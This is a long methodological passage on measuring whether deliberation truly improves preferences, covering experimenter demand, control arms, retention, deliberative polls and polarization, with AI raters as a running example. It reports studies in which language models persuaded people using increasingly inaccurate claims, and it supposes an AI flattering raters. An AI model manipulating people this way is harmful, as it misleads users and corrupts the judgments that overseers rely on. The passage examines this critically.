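Random assignment offers little protection against experimenter demand. de Quidt and colleagues illustrate this with a dictator game, in which one person decides how much of $10 to share with another. Suppose someone would naturally give $4 whether or not the recipient knows about the choice. She gives $5 when the recipient knows, because she guesses that the researcher wants generosity, and nothing when the recipient doesn't, because she guesses that the researcher wants selfishness. The measured effect of the recipient's knowledge is then $5, though the true effect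 is zero. Random assignment would not fix this, because the two versions of the game themselves prompt the different guesses.

The researchers' solution is to create demand on purpose, in both directions, and see how far it can move people. In slightly simplified form, their model gives a participant the utility

U(a) = v(a) + a × φ × E(h).

The action *a* could be the amount she gives, and v(a) is what that action is worth to her in itself. The variable *h* is 1 if the researcher hopes for a high action and −1 if the researcher hopes for a low one, and E(h) is her best guess of *h*. The weight φ is how much she cares about pleasing the researcher. If she does not care, or has no idea what the researcher wants, she chooses her *natural action*, the one that maximises v alone. Otherwise she departs from it to please the researcher.

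Some participants now read that the researcher expects a high action, and others that the researcher expects a low one. If a<sup>+</sup> and a<sup>−</sup> are the average actions in these two groups, the natural action should lie between them:

a<sup>−</sup> ≤ a ≤ a<sup>+</sup>.

This requires that people do not, on balance, defy the researcher, and that the explicit statement is at least as informative as any hints in the design. Suppose the hints point to a high action with a strength of 0.3, on a scale where 1 is certainty, and the statement points to a low action with a strength of 0.5. By Bayes' rule, a participant's guess about what the researcher wants becomes (0.3 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.3 × 0.5), or about −0.24. She now thinks the researcher wants a low action, so she goes below her natural action and the lower bound holds. If the hints had a strength of 0.7 instead, her guess would still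 be positive, at about 0.31. Her action would stay above its natural level, and the supposed lower bound would be too high.

de Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people. The 11 tasks were a dictator game, both roles in an ultimatum game and in a trust game, a lying game, two investment choices, a choice between money now and later, and a tedious typing task with and without pay. In the weak version of the method, participants read that the researchers expected people with these instructions to do more, or less, than they normally would. The gap between the two directions averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks it was not statistically significant. In the strong version, participants read "You will do us a favor if" they did more, or less, than normal. The average gap was then 0.6 standard deviations, and in one task it exceeded 1.

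For a choice that splits 60 to 40, one standard deviation is about 49 percentage points. A gap of 0.13 standard deviations would be about 6 points, or 13 of the 200 raters, and a gap of 0.6 would be about 29 points, or 59 raters. The net change of 30 raters in the example is larger than the typical effect of the weak instructions and smaller than that of the strong ones. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because games with small sums of money are very different from a question about a dying father.

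The assumption about defiance seems safe, at least for these games. In one experiment, people played a game normally and then again with a strong instruction. About 65 per cent moved in the requested direction, 30 per cent did not move, and only 5 per cent moved the other way.

The method can also put bounds on the difference between two groups. In the typing task, de Quidt and colleagues compared people who earned a cent for every 100 points with people who earned nothing extra. The pay raised effort by 0.67 to 0.75 standard deviations under the weak instructions, and by 0.23 to 1.21 under the strong ones. Even someone very worried about demand could conclude that the pay increased effort, though not by how much.

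Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, looked for demand effects in political science, where participants usually report an attitude and have no money at stake. They repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some participants what the study was meant to show. In one experiment, some participants read an article that stressed a white supremacist group's right to free speech, and then everyone reported how willing they were to let the group hold a rally. On average, telling participants the hypothesis did not change the results. When the researchers also paid people to answer in line with the hypothesis, they sometimes found a difference, but it disappeared when they combined all five experiments.

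These results are somewhat easier to achieve than the bounds of de Quidt and colleagues, because Mummolo and Peterson tested whether demand alters the difference between two groups. A wish to please that moved both groups equally would not show up. Still, later work found similar results. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) acted as a dishonest researcher might, using strong instructions to push the two sides of a comparison in opposite directions. They could not eliminate or reverse any of four well-known effects, either online or in a laboratory. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

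### Answers that look respectable

*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that other people would approve of. It can occur even if the researcher has no preferred answer, or prefers the less respectable one. After a discussion, a rater might choose comfort care because it now sounds like the humane option, while still believing that the doctors should keep trying.

Anonymity is the usual remedy. But emphasizing it heavily may suggest to participants that the researcher expects them to behave badly, a possibility the economist George Loewenstein has raised about one well-known study. The effect of anonymity also varies in size. De Quidt and colleagues compared their dictator games with four earlier studies that varied anonymity and one in Sierra Leone that varied whether a white foreigner was present. Across these five studies, the changes reduced giving by about 21 per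 cent on average. In the dictator games, the weak instructions produced a gap of 17 per cent and the strong ones a gap of 42 per cent. Two of the anonymity studies found effects close to 42 per cent or larger. A before-and-after study also has to link each person's two answers, which makes complete anonymity harder to arrange and harder for participants to believe in.

In a *list experiment*, raters report how many statements they agree with, without saying which. Half see four statements about medical care, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would stop treatment to spare the family the cost." If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 30 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement. Reporting only a count hides individual answers, except for raters who agree with all the statements or none. The method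 cannot show which raters changed their minds, and it is very imprecise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, two groups of 100 raters give an estimate with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. Getting the margin down to 5 points would take about 3,000 raters in each group.

Researchers can also discourage false answers by attaching real consequences to them. For example, a question about charity might involve an actual donation. De Quidt and colleagues found that this helped less than they expected. People who made choices for real money followed the weak and strong instructions about as readily as people who made hypothetical choices, perhaps because the sums were small. In the typing task, the strong instructions had about 3.5 times as much effect without performance pay as with it, but the weak instructions showed no such pattern. Most questions of value have no obvious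 real choice to attach, and researchers can't pay raters for a correct answer about the end of a stranger's life.

### Longer and more sociable procedures

Most of this reassuring evidence comes from short online tasks. Mummolo and Peterson note that, according to theories of demand, it is least likely to appear in automated studies, because no researcher is present to give subtle cues. Participants also normally see only one version of the material, so to guess the hypothesis they would have to work out what the other versions say. A rater who answers a question, reads several pages on comfort care and then sees the same question again can guess the hypothesis much more easily.

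A researcher writing on a World Bank blog doubts that the results of de Quidt and colleagues carry over to field experiments, where people may receive life-changing sums, meet the staff repeatedly and suspect that their answers will affect future payments. In his evaluation of a business plan competition, firms that had received support overstated their number of employees to the government. Raters who depend on a developer for regular work are in a somewhat similar position. People who have spent a friendly weekend at a deliberative poll are too, though to a lesser degree.

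In the model, a long procedure can strengthen both the hints and the wish to please. A greater wish to please widens the bounds, because it also makes people more responsive to the explicit statements, but the method remains valid. Stronger hints are a more serious problem, because a single sentence saying that the developer expects A may not outweigh twenty minutes with an AI system that kept returning to the merits of B. The natural answer could then lie outside the bounds.

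Telling people which answer the researcher expects may also change what they really think. Participants in a dictator game have little reason to take that expectation as advice. But a rater who believes that the developer has consulted doctors might reasonably treat "we expect people to choose B" as evidence that B is better, and her natural answer would then shift toward B. De Quidt and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can fail if the instructions affect the natural action in this way.

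Participants may also feel that they ought to change their answer, whichever option they first chose. A moderator who praises open minds conveys this without favouring A or B, so statements that favour one side would not measure this pressure. Participants may instead feel pressure to keep their answer. Mummolo and Peterson mention two political scientists who asked their key question only in the final survey of a series, because they feared that people would otherwise feel obliged to keep their opinions steady.

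The average gap of 0.13 standard deviations is therefore a poor guide to how much experimenter demand a deliberative poll or a long conversation creates. Researchers could apply the method within such a procedure, using stronger instructions and telling some participants that most people change their answer and others that most people keep it.

### Control arms

Researchers can most easily measure an artefact with a separate group, or *arm*, that goes through everything except the part under test. They assign participants to the arms at random. For the end-of-life question, a developer could run these arms alongside the full procedure.

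| Arm | What the raters do | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | Answer twice, with the same gap and nothing in between | Noise, regression to the mean and practice at the question |
| Neutral discussion | Answer twice, with an equally long briefing and AI discussion about another subject in between | Tiredness and the effect of friendly contact, when compared with asking again |
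| Second answer only | Go through the full procedure but answer only at the end | Pressure to stick to a first answer, or to be seen to change it |
| Swapped lengths | Go through the full procedure, with reply B rewritten to be longer than A | A tired preference for the shorter reply |
| Stated hopes | Go through the full procedure, then read that the developer expects A, or expects B | Experimenter demand |
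| Private answer | Go through the full procedure, then give a second answer that nobody can trace | Social desirability |

Many studies have a control group that covers only part of this. In the European deliberative poll that Sanders analysed, the control group removes the effect of answering surveys repeatedly, but not the effect of three days of attention and hospitality. Experiments that ask people to endorse principles sometimes include *control axioms*, which are decoy principles that people have no good reason to accept. These are meant to catch participants who approve of whatever they see.

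Suppose support for B rises by 15 percentage points after the full procedure, by 1 point when raters only answer again, and by 4 points after the neutral discussion. About 11 of the 15 points then depend on what the raters read and discussed about end-of-life care. To allow for experimenter demand, the developer adds a written statement to both the full procedure and the neutral discussion, telling some raters that it expects A and others that it expects B. Among raters told that it expects A, support for B rises by 12 points after the full procedure and by 2 after the neutral discussion. Among those told that it expects B, the rises are 18 and 6 points.

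The lowest estimate of the content's effect assumes that demand worked against B in the full procedure and for B in the neutral discussion, which gives 12 − 6 = 6 points. The highest assumes the reverse, which gives 18 − 2 = 16 points. If the method's assumptions hold, the content moved a net 6 to 16 per cent of raters toward B. With 200 raters in each arm, though, each estimate would have a sampling error of about 9 points in either direction. Reducing that to 3 points would take roughly 2,000 raters per arm.

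de Quidt and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative for demand. Researchers can repeat the question at the end of a study, this time with a statement of what they expect, instead of recruiting separate groups. In their two games this gave bounds similar to those from separate groups. Raters who have already answered the end-of-life question twice may be less willing to change a third time, especially if they remember what they said, and the bounds would then come out too narrow.

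## Whether the change lasts

The case for asking people again weeks or months after a discussion is that they will still have any good reasons they had for changing their minds, but will no longer be influenced by the mood of the discussion, the other people in the room or the wish to please a friendly moderator. A new view should therefore last if it rests on good reasons and fade if it depended on those influences. This argument follows Rawls's requirement that a considered judgment be stable over time.

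*Retention* is the size of a shift at a later date divided by its size straight after the procedure. If support for comfort care rises by 10 percentage points after a discussion and is still 4 points above its starting level a month later, retention is 4/10, or 40 per cent. Opinions can also drift for unrelated reasons, so researchers with a control group subtract whatever change occurred there:

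R = [(P<sub>later</sub> − P<sub>before</sub>) − (C<sub>later</sub> − C<sub>before</sub>)] / [(P<sub>after</sub> − P<sub>before</sub>) − (C<sub>after</sub> − C<sub>before</sub>)].

P is the average answer among participants and C is the average in the control group. If C did not change at first but rose by 3 points over the month, the discussion accounts for only 1 of the 4 remaining points. Retention is then 1 point out of the initial 10, or 10 per cent.

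A stable average can hide a lot of switching. Suppose 110 of the 200 raters still prefer reply B a month later, just as they did after the discussion. Retention is 100 per cent. But if 25 of the 40 raters who had switched to B went back to A while 25 others moved from A to B, only 15 of the 40 kept their new view. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar pattern among people who rated the same political statements three times. On statements that the researchers left alone, the average rating moved by only a point or two out of 100. Yet 11 per cent of those ratings had crossed from agreement to disagreement, or the reverse, within minutes, and 12 per cent had done so a week later. Researchers should therefore also report how many of the people who switched kept their new view, though some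 will go back simply because noise moved them in the first place.

### America in One Room

The best-known test of whether the effects of deliberation last began in September 2019, when 523 registered voters met at a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend as part of a deliberative poll called America in One Room. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited them and a control group of 844 from the same national panel. Before and after the weekend, participants rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

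Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, focused on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. On each, at least 15 per cent of Democrats had started at one end of the scale and at least 15 per cent of Republicans at the other. After the weekend the party averages were closer together on 22 of the 26, and some of the changes were very large.

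| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

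The control group hardly changed. Feelings between the parties also improved. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19.5 to 32.6 and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20.2 to 34.6, while the control group's ratings moved by less than a point. The organisers later publicised a bigger rise, from 5 to 29, among the Republicans with the most extreme policy views, but that figure comes from only ten people.

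By July 2020, ten months later, most of the change in policy views had gone. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Over the weekend, participants had moved to the left on four of the five topics and to the right on the economy. In July their scores still differed somewhat from the original ones, but almost none of that difference remained after the researchers accounted for changes in the control group. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), the organisers' explanation of the project for a general audience, also reports that most of the change had disappeared a year after the event, both on policy and in how warmly people felt toward the other party, although the researchers last asked the policy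 questions at ten months.

Fishkin and his co-authors do not regard the reversion as a failure, because a deliberative poll is meant to find out what people think when the issues are fresh and they have just weighed the competing arguments. Afterwards memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news sources, and in this case also to a bitter election campaign. That is a reasonable defence of using the Dallas answers as advice to policy makers, but anyone who relies on it can't also claim that those answers were better because they were stable.

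### Votes and engagement a year later

Some effects did last. In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Participants were also following the campaign more closely and more likely to think that their political opinions were worth hearing. By July they had become more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. That knowledge had not increased by the end of the weekend, so they had presumably learned it on their own afterwards. Fishkin and colleagues call this combination a civic awakening.

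Most of the difference in voting must have come from something other than the leftward shift in policy views over the weekend. Moving one voter in a hundred from Trump to Biden changes the gap between them by two points, so a difference of 24 points is equivalent to about 12 voters in every hundred changing sides. The researchers estimate that the shift in policy views raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points, or 6 among people who had started slightly left of centre. The pandemic is unlikely to explain the rest, because participants and controls with similar policy views rated the government's response to it similarly.

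People willing to spend a weekend in Dallas may also have already differed from the control group. The researchers used the control group's characteristics and opinions from before the event to model how its members planned to vote, then applied the model to the participants. It was accurate for most of them and underestimated support for Biden mainly among people slightly left of centre. This suggests that the event did affect that group, but that its overall effect was smaller than the raw gap between participants and the control group.

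Participants' votes also matched their policy views more closely than the control group's did, which the researchers take as a sign of better voting. The difference between the groups was largest for the views participants held in July 2020 and smallest for those they held when they left Dallas. If the weekend helped people vote in line with their policy views, it did so more for the views they had gone back to than for those they had reached by deliberating. Greater engagement may well be valuable, but it does not show that participants' answers at the end of the weekend were better.

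*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) looked for similar effects after a 2021 online poll on climate and energy, with 962 participants and a control group of 661. A year later, among people who ranked climate as their most important issue, participants were about 10 per cent more likely than controls to want Democrats to run Congress. Among people who did not think climate important, participants were 23 per cent less likely than controls to want this. No such pattern appeared for crime, which the groups had not discussed. An average across everyone could easily hide two lasting changes in opposite directions. One weakness is that the comparison sorts people by how important they considered climate after the poll, and taking part may have changed who considered it important.

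### The edition on democratic reform

Changes in policy views appeared to last better after a later online edition, in which more than 500 people discussed voting and elections. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up study includes results from about three months later, which can be used to calculate how much of the change remained.

| View | Before | Straight after | Three months later | Retention |
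|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose letting parties challenge voters' eligibility at the polls | 49% | 72% | 59% | 43% |
| Restore the vote to people with felony convictions on release from prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 56% |
| Make sure everyone who wants to vote can do so | 75% | 92% | 85% | 59% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |
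| Make each state's chief electoral officer non-partisan | 49% | 54% | 54% | 100% |
| Keep the current electoral system | 46% | 40% | 39% | 117% |

The three highest figures are the least reliable because they come from the three smallest shifts. If a quarter of 500 people change sides between two surveys, the margin of error on the net change is about 4 percentage points. A measured shift of 5 points could then really be 1 or 9, so we learn very little by dividing by it. The larger shifts kept roughly half their size.

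Even that is probably too high for the poll as a whole. The lab gives figures only for policy proposals on which the change, compared with the control group, was still significant at three months. This leaves out proposals on which opinion had returned to where it started, so average retention cannot be calculated. The table's figures also do not subtract the control group's own changes. So it is unclear whether opinions lasted better here than in 2019 because only three months had passed, because views about elections are less tied to party, or because the lab left out the proposals that faded.

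### Persuasion that lasts

Deliberate persuasion can produce lasting change, so a change that lasts did not necessarily come from good reasoning. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found such an effect in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it, and to rate their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes on average. The researchers gave the model each person's evidence so that it could respond to it directly. A control group talked with the model about a neutral topic.

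In the first of their studies, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. Just over a quarter of the people who argued with the model dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 per cent of the controls. The researchers asked again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change from the level right after the conversation. The margin of error at two months was about 2.3 points either way, so the true loss was probably small. Retention was close to 100 per cent.

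This fits the argument for the test quite well. The model offered specific evidence on a question of fact, and someone who has learned why a piece of evidence fails may never find it convincing again. But the researchers instructed the model to persuade people and chose the direction. The persistence alone does not show whether an AI system could convince people of a false theory for just as long.

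Political persuasion fades more, though far from completely. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Language models tried to move people toward a stance that the researchers had picked in advance, from a politically balanced list covering 707 issues. A conversation with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, moved people by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers contacted people again a month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of that effect remained, or about 4 points.

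The same experiments suggest that what persuades people does not always inform them. The most effective instruction, to concentrate on facts and evidence, made the models 27 per cent more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade did. Conversations that contained more checkable claims also generally moved people further, but the claims became less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to concentrate on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

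The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, and the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. People may respond to the volume of apparent evidence, which becomes less reliable as a model produces more of it. Either way, someone who still holds a new view after a month may hold it because of an accurate claim or a false one, and measuring retention does not distinguish the two.

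### A lasting change that nobody argued for

Strandberg and colleagues went further and gave people no argument. They asked 140 people at Lund University in Sweden how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as a proposal to put schools back under national control. Participants marked their answers on a tablet, and an experimenter then went through four of the answers with each person. Without the participants' knowledge, the tablet had moved two of those four to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only read out each statement and the position shown, while the others also explained why they held that position. Anyone who noticed a wrong answer could correct it.

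People corrected 48 per cent of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own. When they rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later, 73 per cent of the ratings for accepted answers were on the false side of the scale, and 41 per cent still were a week later. For corrected answers, the figure was 10 per cent both times.

People were more likely to correct views that were both strong and confident, so accepted and corrected answers are not strictly comparable. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, because the tablet randomly selected which to alter. In that comparison, the false feedback moved ratings by 12.8 points out of 100 within minutes. After a week the effect was about 4.6 points, or 36 per cent of the original, which is about the same proportion of GPT-4o's effect that remained after a month.

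Explaining an accepted answer made the change larger. Accepted answers moved 16.7 points more than corrected ones among people who had only read them out, and about 26 points more among those who had also given reasons. Both effects shrank over the following week, but the researchers found no sign that the extra effect of giving reasons shrank faster. A second experiment, with 232 people, replicated these findings.

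This finding complicates the argument that a view held for reasons will last. The participants had reasons, but they had invented them to explain an answer they never gave. A developer who asked raters to justify each choice in writing might make those choices more stable in the same way, including any made by mistake or under pressure from an AI system. The justifications would also look like evidence of careful thought.

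### Reading persistence and decay

Persistence is evidence of improvement only if improvements last more often than other shifts do. Suppose that 70 per cent of improvements and 60 per cent of other shifts last a month. A researcher who initially gives improvement a 50 per cent probability should raise it to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.6), or 54 per cent, if the shift lasts, and lower it to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or 43 per cent, if it fades. Such small changes would hardly justify the effort of finding everyone again. These experiments don't show that the real difference is large.

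If a changed preference lasts a month, tiredness, a passing mood or a misplaced click is unlikely to explain it. But people who have defended an answer aloud may be reluctant to abandon it, however they reached it. An answer can also stay steady because the persuasion continues, as when a rater keeps using the AI system that first recommended comfort care and hears the case for it every week. Measuring retention among people who have had no further contact with the system would help show whether the change lasts without repeated persuasion.

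A change that fades is just as ambiguous. The rater may have held the new view only because of the people in the room. Or she may have judged well and then forgotten the survival figures that convinced her, or gone home to relatives who all disagree. She may even have gone back to A because she read more and found a mistake in the briefing, in which case going back was itself an improvement.

Researchers can distinguish forgetting from rejection fairly easily. At the follow-up, they can ask the question, show the original briefing again, and then ask the question again. Raters who return to B had probably forgotten the reasons, while raters who remember the briefing and still prefer A have probably stopped finding it convincing. A control group that reads the briefing for the first time at the follow-up would show how much of the return to B comes just from reading it.

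### Dropouts and timing

A shift can look more durable than it was when some people don't answer the follow-up. If 160 of the 200 raters reply after a month and their shift toward B is still the full 15 points, retention appears to be 100 per cent. But if the other 40 have all gone back to their first answers, the shift across the whole group is 160/200 × 15 = 12 points, and retention is 80 per cent. Costello and colleagues checked for this by assuming that the 14 per cent of participants who did not complete the follow-up had all returned to their original belief. The effect was still 12.7 points, about three quarters of its original size.

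The check on America in One Room was weaker. Fishkin and colleagues showed that the differences between participants and controls in age, education, party and similar characteristics stayed much the same from one survey to the next, which makes it unlikely that dropouts explain the gap in voting. But participants who disliked the weekend may have been less willing to answer more questions about it than participants of the same age and party who liked it.

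The interval before the follow-up matters too. After a few days, people may remember their last answer and repeat it to seem consistent. After a year, a pandemic or an election may have given them new reasons to change their answer. Comparison with a control group removes the effect of events that move both groups equally, but not of events that participants see differently because of what they learned.

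A single follow-up also cannot show whether a shift has settled or is still fading. If a 10-point shift has shrunk to 4 points after one month and keeps shrinking by the same proportion each month, about 0.6 points will remain after three months, compared with 4 if it has settled. Researchers need at least two follow-ups to tell the difference, and they should fix the dates in advance so that they cannot pick whichever gives the better result.

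The right interval also depends on what the answers are for. A government that wants advice on a bill next month can use opinions that will fade within a year. A worker choosing a pension has to live with the choice for decades. A developer who trains an AI system on raters' second answers is somewhere in between, since the system may keep acting on those answers long after the raters have returned to their first answers.

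## Whether people who start apart come together

Suppose one rater starts out convinced that doctors should keep treating the dying father, and another is just as convinced that they should stop. They read different material, think about it on their own, and both end up preferring comfort care. Their starting views were opposed, so those views can't explain the agreement, and neither rater influenced the other. The most likely explanation is that the case for comfort care is strong enough to convince people who started on either side.

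This argument holds only if the two raters reasoned separately, and in most reflection procedures people don't. If both raters read the same briefing and it exaggerates the pain of intensive care, both will move toward comfort care. In a group discussion, some people go along with the majority to avoid an argument. A confident nurse who talks for half the session may win over everyone else, whether or not she is right. At America in One Room, the parties moved closer together on most of the divisive proposals, but everyone had read the same briefing and heard the same panels.

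A persuader can also deliberately make people's views converge. When Teng and colleagues told their chatbot to push high moral ratings down and low ones up, the gap between the two groups of ratings shrank from 4.3 points to 2.5.

### Spread and slope

The simplest measure of convergence is the change in *spread*, for example in the standard deviation of everyone's answers. Spread ignores where each person started, so researchers also calculate a *slope*, which is the *b* in

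E(O<sub>1</sub>) = a + b × O<sub>0</sub>,

where O<sub>0</sub> is a person's earlier answer and O<sub>1</sub> the later one. If the slope is near 0, people's starting views no longer predict where they finish. A slope of 1 means that people moved together and kept their distance from one another, and a slope above 1 means that they moved apart.

Suppose four raters score how strongly they favour comfort care on a scale from 0 to 10, and their starting scores are 3, 4, 6 and 7.

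| Later answers | Spread | Slope | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | Disappears | 0 | Everyone converged |
| 5, 6, 8, 9 | Unchanged | 1 | Everyone moved by the same amount |
| 1, 3, 7, 9 | Doubles | 2 | The two sides moved apart |
| 6, 3, 7, 4 | Unchanged | 0 | People changed places |

A low slope is not enough to show that people have come together. In the last row, the four raters' later answers are unrelated to their earlier ones, but the raters disagree as much as they did before.

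Noise lowers the slope, because of regression to the mean. With as much noise as in the earlier example of ratings on a nine-point scale, a group whose members all shifted by the same amount, a true slope of 1, would show a slope of 0.8 and appear to have converged slightly. A group that moved apart, with a true slope of 1.2, would show 0.96 and appear to have stayed about as far apart as before. A control group that answers twice with nothing in between helps to correct this. If its slope is 0.8 and the slope after a discussion is 0.6, the corrected slope is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. This assumes that first answers were equally noisy in both groups and that the control group's real views did not change.

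### Groups that start on the same side

Discussion can also drive people apart. *Group polarization* is the tendency of a group's average view to move further in the direction it already leaned. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought wide attention to the effect, and his paper *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) offers two main explanations for it.

One explanation is that the group's *argument pool* is lopsided. Suppose six raters all lean toward continuing treatment, and each knows two arguments for it and one against. Together they know six arguments for treatment but only two against, because several of them share the same objection. Once they have shared everything, each rater's balance of arguments has gone from two to one to three to one. She could reasonably become more confident, given what she has heard. Her mistake, if it is one, is treating the group's arguments as a fair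 sample of all the arguments. The imbalance gets worse if members keep quiet about points against the group's view.

The other explanation is *social comparison*. People want to think well of themselves and want others to think well of them. A rater who considers herself a firm defender of patients' lives may find that everyone else in the room is at least as firm, and take a firmer position so that she still compares well with them. To shift in this way, she needs to know only what the others think, not their reasons.

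Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie tested the effect in Colorado in 2005 with 63 people in ten small groups, mostly of six. Some groups came from Boulder, which is mainly liberal, and the others from Colorado Springs, which is mainly conservative. All of them discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Their 2007 paper, *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, reports that the liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

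Opinions also became more alike inside the groups. A researcher who looked only at individual groups would therefore have found convergence, even though the two cities had moved apart. People in a group can agree because they started on the same side and heard little from the other, so convergence is informative only among people who started far enough apart.

The same team's later article, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), adds that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more uniform. This makes it less likely that people were just saying what their group wanted to hear. It does not rule out social comparison, since people may still compare themselves with the others when their answers are private. To separate the effect of social comparison from that of arguments, researchers could have some groups exchange arguments without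 revealing their positions, and others reveal their positions without giving arguments.

### Mixed groups with a moderator

Deliberative polls show a very different pattern. A pooled analysis of 21 polls covers 5,736 participants in 372 small groups and 139 policy issues, giving 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue. The group's average position moved toward the nearer end of the scale in only 45 per cent of these pairings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average movement was 0.022 toward the middle.

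Answers within a group became more alike in about 60 per cent of cases, but not by much. The standard deviation fell by 0.013 on average, slightly less than if one person at each extreme of a typical group of twenty had moved a tenth of the scale inwards. The groups also showed little sign of deferring to their more privileged members, as their averages moved toward the starting views of the men, the better educated or the better paid slightly less than half the time. The typical participant's answer still moved by about a fifth of the scale, so these results weren't due to people keeping their original views.

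Several features of a deliberative poll could explain the contrast with Colorado. Organisers assign the random sample to groups at random, so most groups contain both sides. The briefings and experts supply arguments that a group might lack, and Sunstein (2000) mainly credits these materials. Moderators try to stop anyone from dominating and discourage people from announcing which policy they support. Participants don't vote or try to reach a joint decision, and they record their views privately, which leaves less opportunity for social comparison. Because deliberative polls combine all these features, the contrast doesn't show which of them matters.

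The analysts, who included Fishkin, conclude that participants were mostly weighing the merits, because social pressure would have produced stronger and more regular patterns. This is reasonable evidence against strong conformity within groups, but much weaker evidence against a slanted briefing. A briefing that pushed every group toward the same policy would make groups that already favoured it more extreme and groups that opposed it more moderate. Over many issues, these effects could roughly cancel out and leave a figure close to 50 per cent.

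### Who changed places

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, suggest looking for something other than convergence. If everyone edges toward the average, people may simply be conforming. If some sceptics become supporters while some supporters become sceptics, people have more plausibly reconsidered. The researchers call this reshuffling *opinion mixing*, and measure it with a rank correlation known as Kendall's τ. For every pair of people, they check whether the one who was more favourable before is still the more favourable one afterwards:

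τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / (all pairs).

If everyone keeps the same rank, τ is 1, even if the whole group shifts or spreads out. If half the pairs reverse their order, as in the last row of the table above, τ is 0.

They also measured the percentage change in the variance of the answers. Another measure, *mean reversion*, is the correlation between a person's first answer and her later change, with the sign reversed. It is positive when the slope is below 1. Noise affects both τ and mean reversion. If people answered at random both times, mean reversion would be about 0.71.

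The data come from two online deliberative polls that Stanford researchers ran with Meta. The 2022 poll, on bullying and safety in virtual reality, had 6,342 participants from 32 countries. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529. The organisers randomly assigned people either to take part or to a control group that only answered the two surveys.

| Measure | 2022, took part | 2022, control | 2023, took part | 2023, control |
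|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| Median mean reversion | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |

The control groups are the most instructive part of the table, because people who had read and discussed nothing came closer together on nearly every question. Without a control group, an organiser would have attributed that convergence to the discussions. Almost all of the mean reversion also appeared without any discussion.

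Participants changed places more than the controls on 97 per cent of the questions in 2022 and 93 per cent in 2023, but the difference was small. In 2022, about 38 pairs in 100 changed order among participants (τ = 0.248), compared with about 35 among the controls (τ = 0.296). So most of the reshuffling that year would have happened without discussion, which added two or three pairs in every hundred. Part of that difference could also come from participants answering less carefully the second time, because the controls did nothing as tiring as several online sessions.

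Even real reshuffling of opinions may not come from good reasoning. If each room has one persuasive speaker, and these speakers favour different answers, people will move in different directions depending on their room. An AI system that flattered some raters into choosing A and others into choosing B would also produce a lot of reshuffling.

To see what moved people, Goyal and colleagues used a third poll, held in 2021 with 617 people from 38 American colleges and universities. Language models scored 6,232 statements from 116 rooms on whether each supported or opposed the proposal, how well the speaker justified it, and whether it added anything new. The support scale ran from 0 for opposition to 2 for support. When a room's average support score was one point higher, opinion in that room moved about 1.6 points further toward the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10, after adjusting for where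 opinion had started. People who had said nothing on the topic moved by about 1.2 points.

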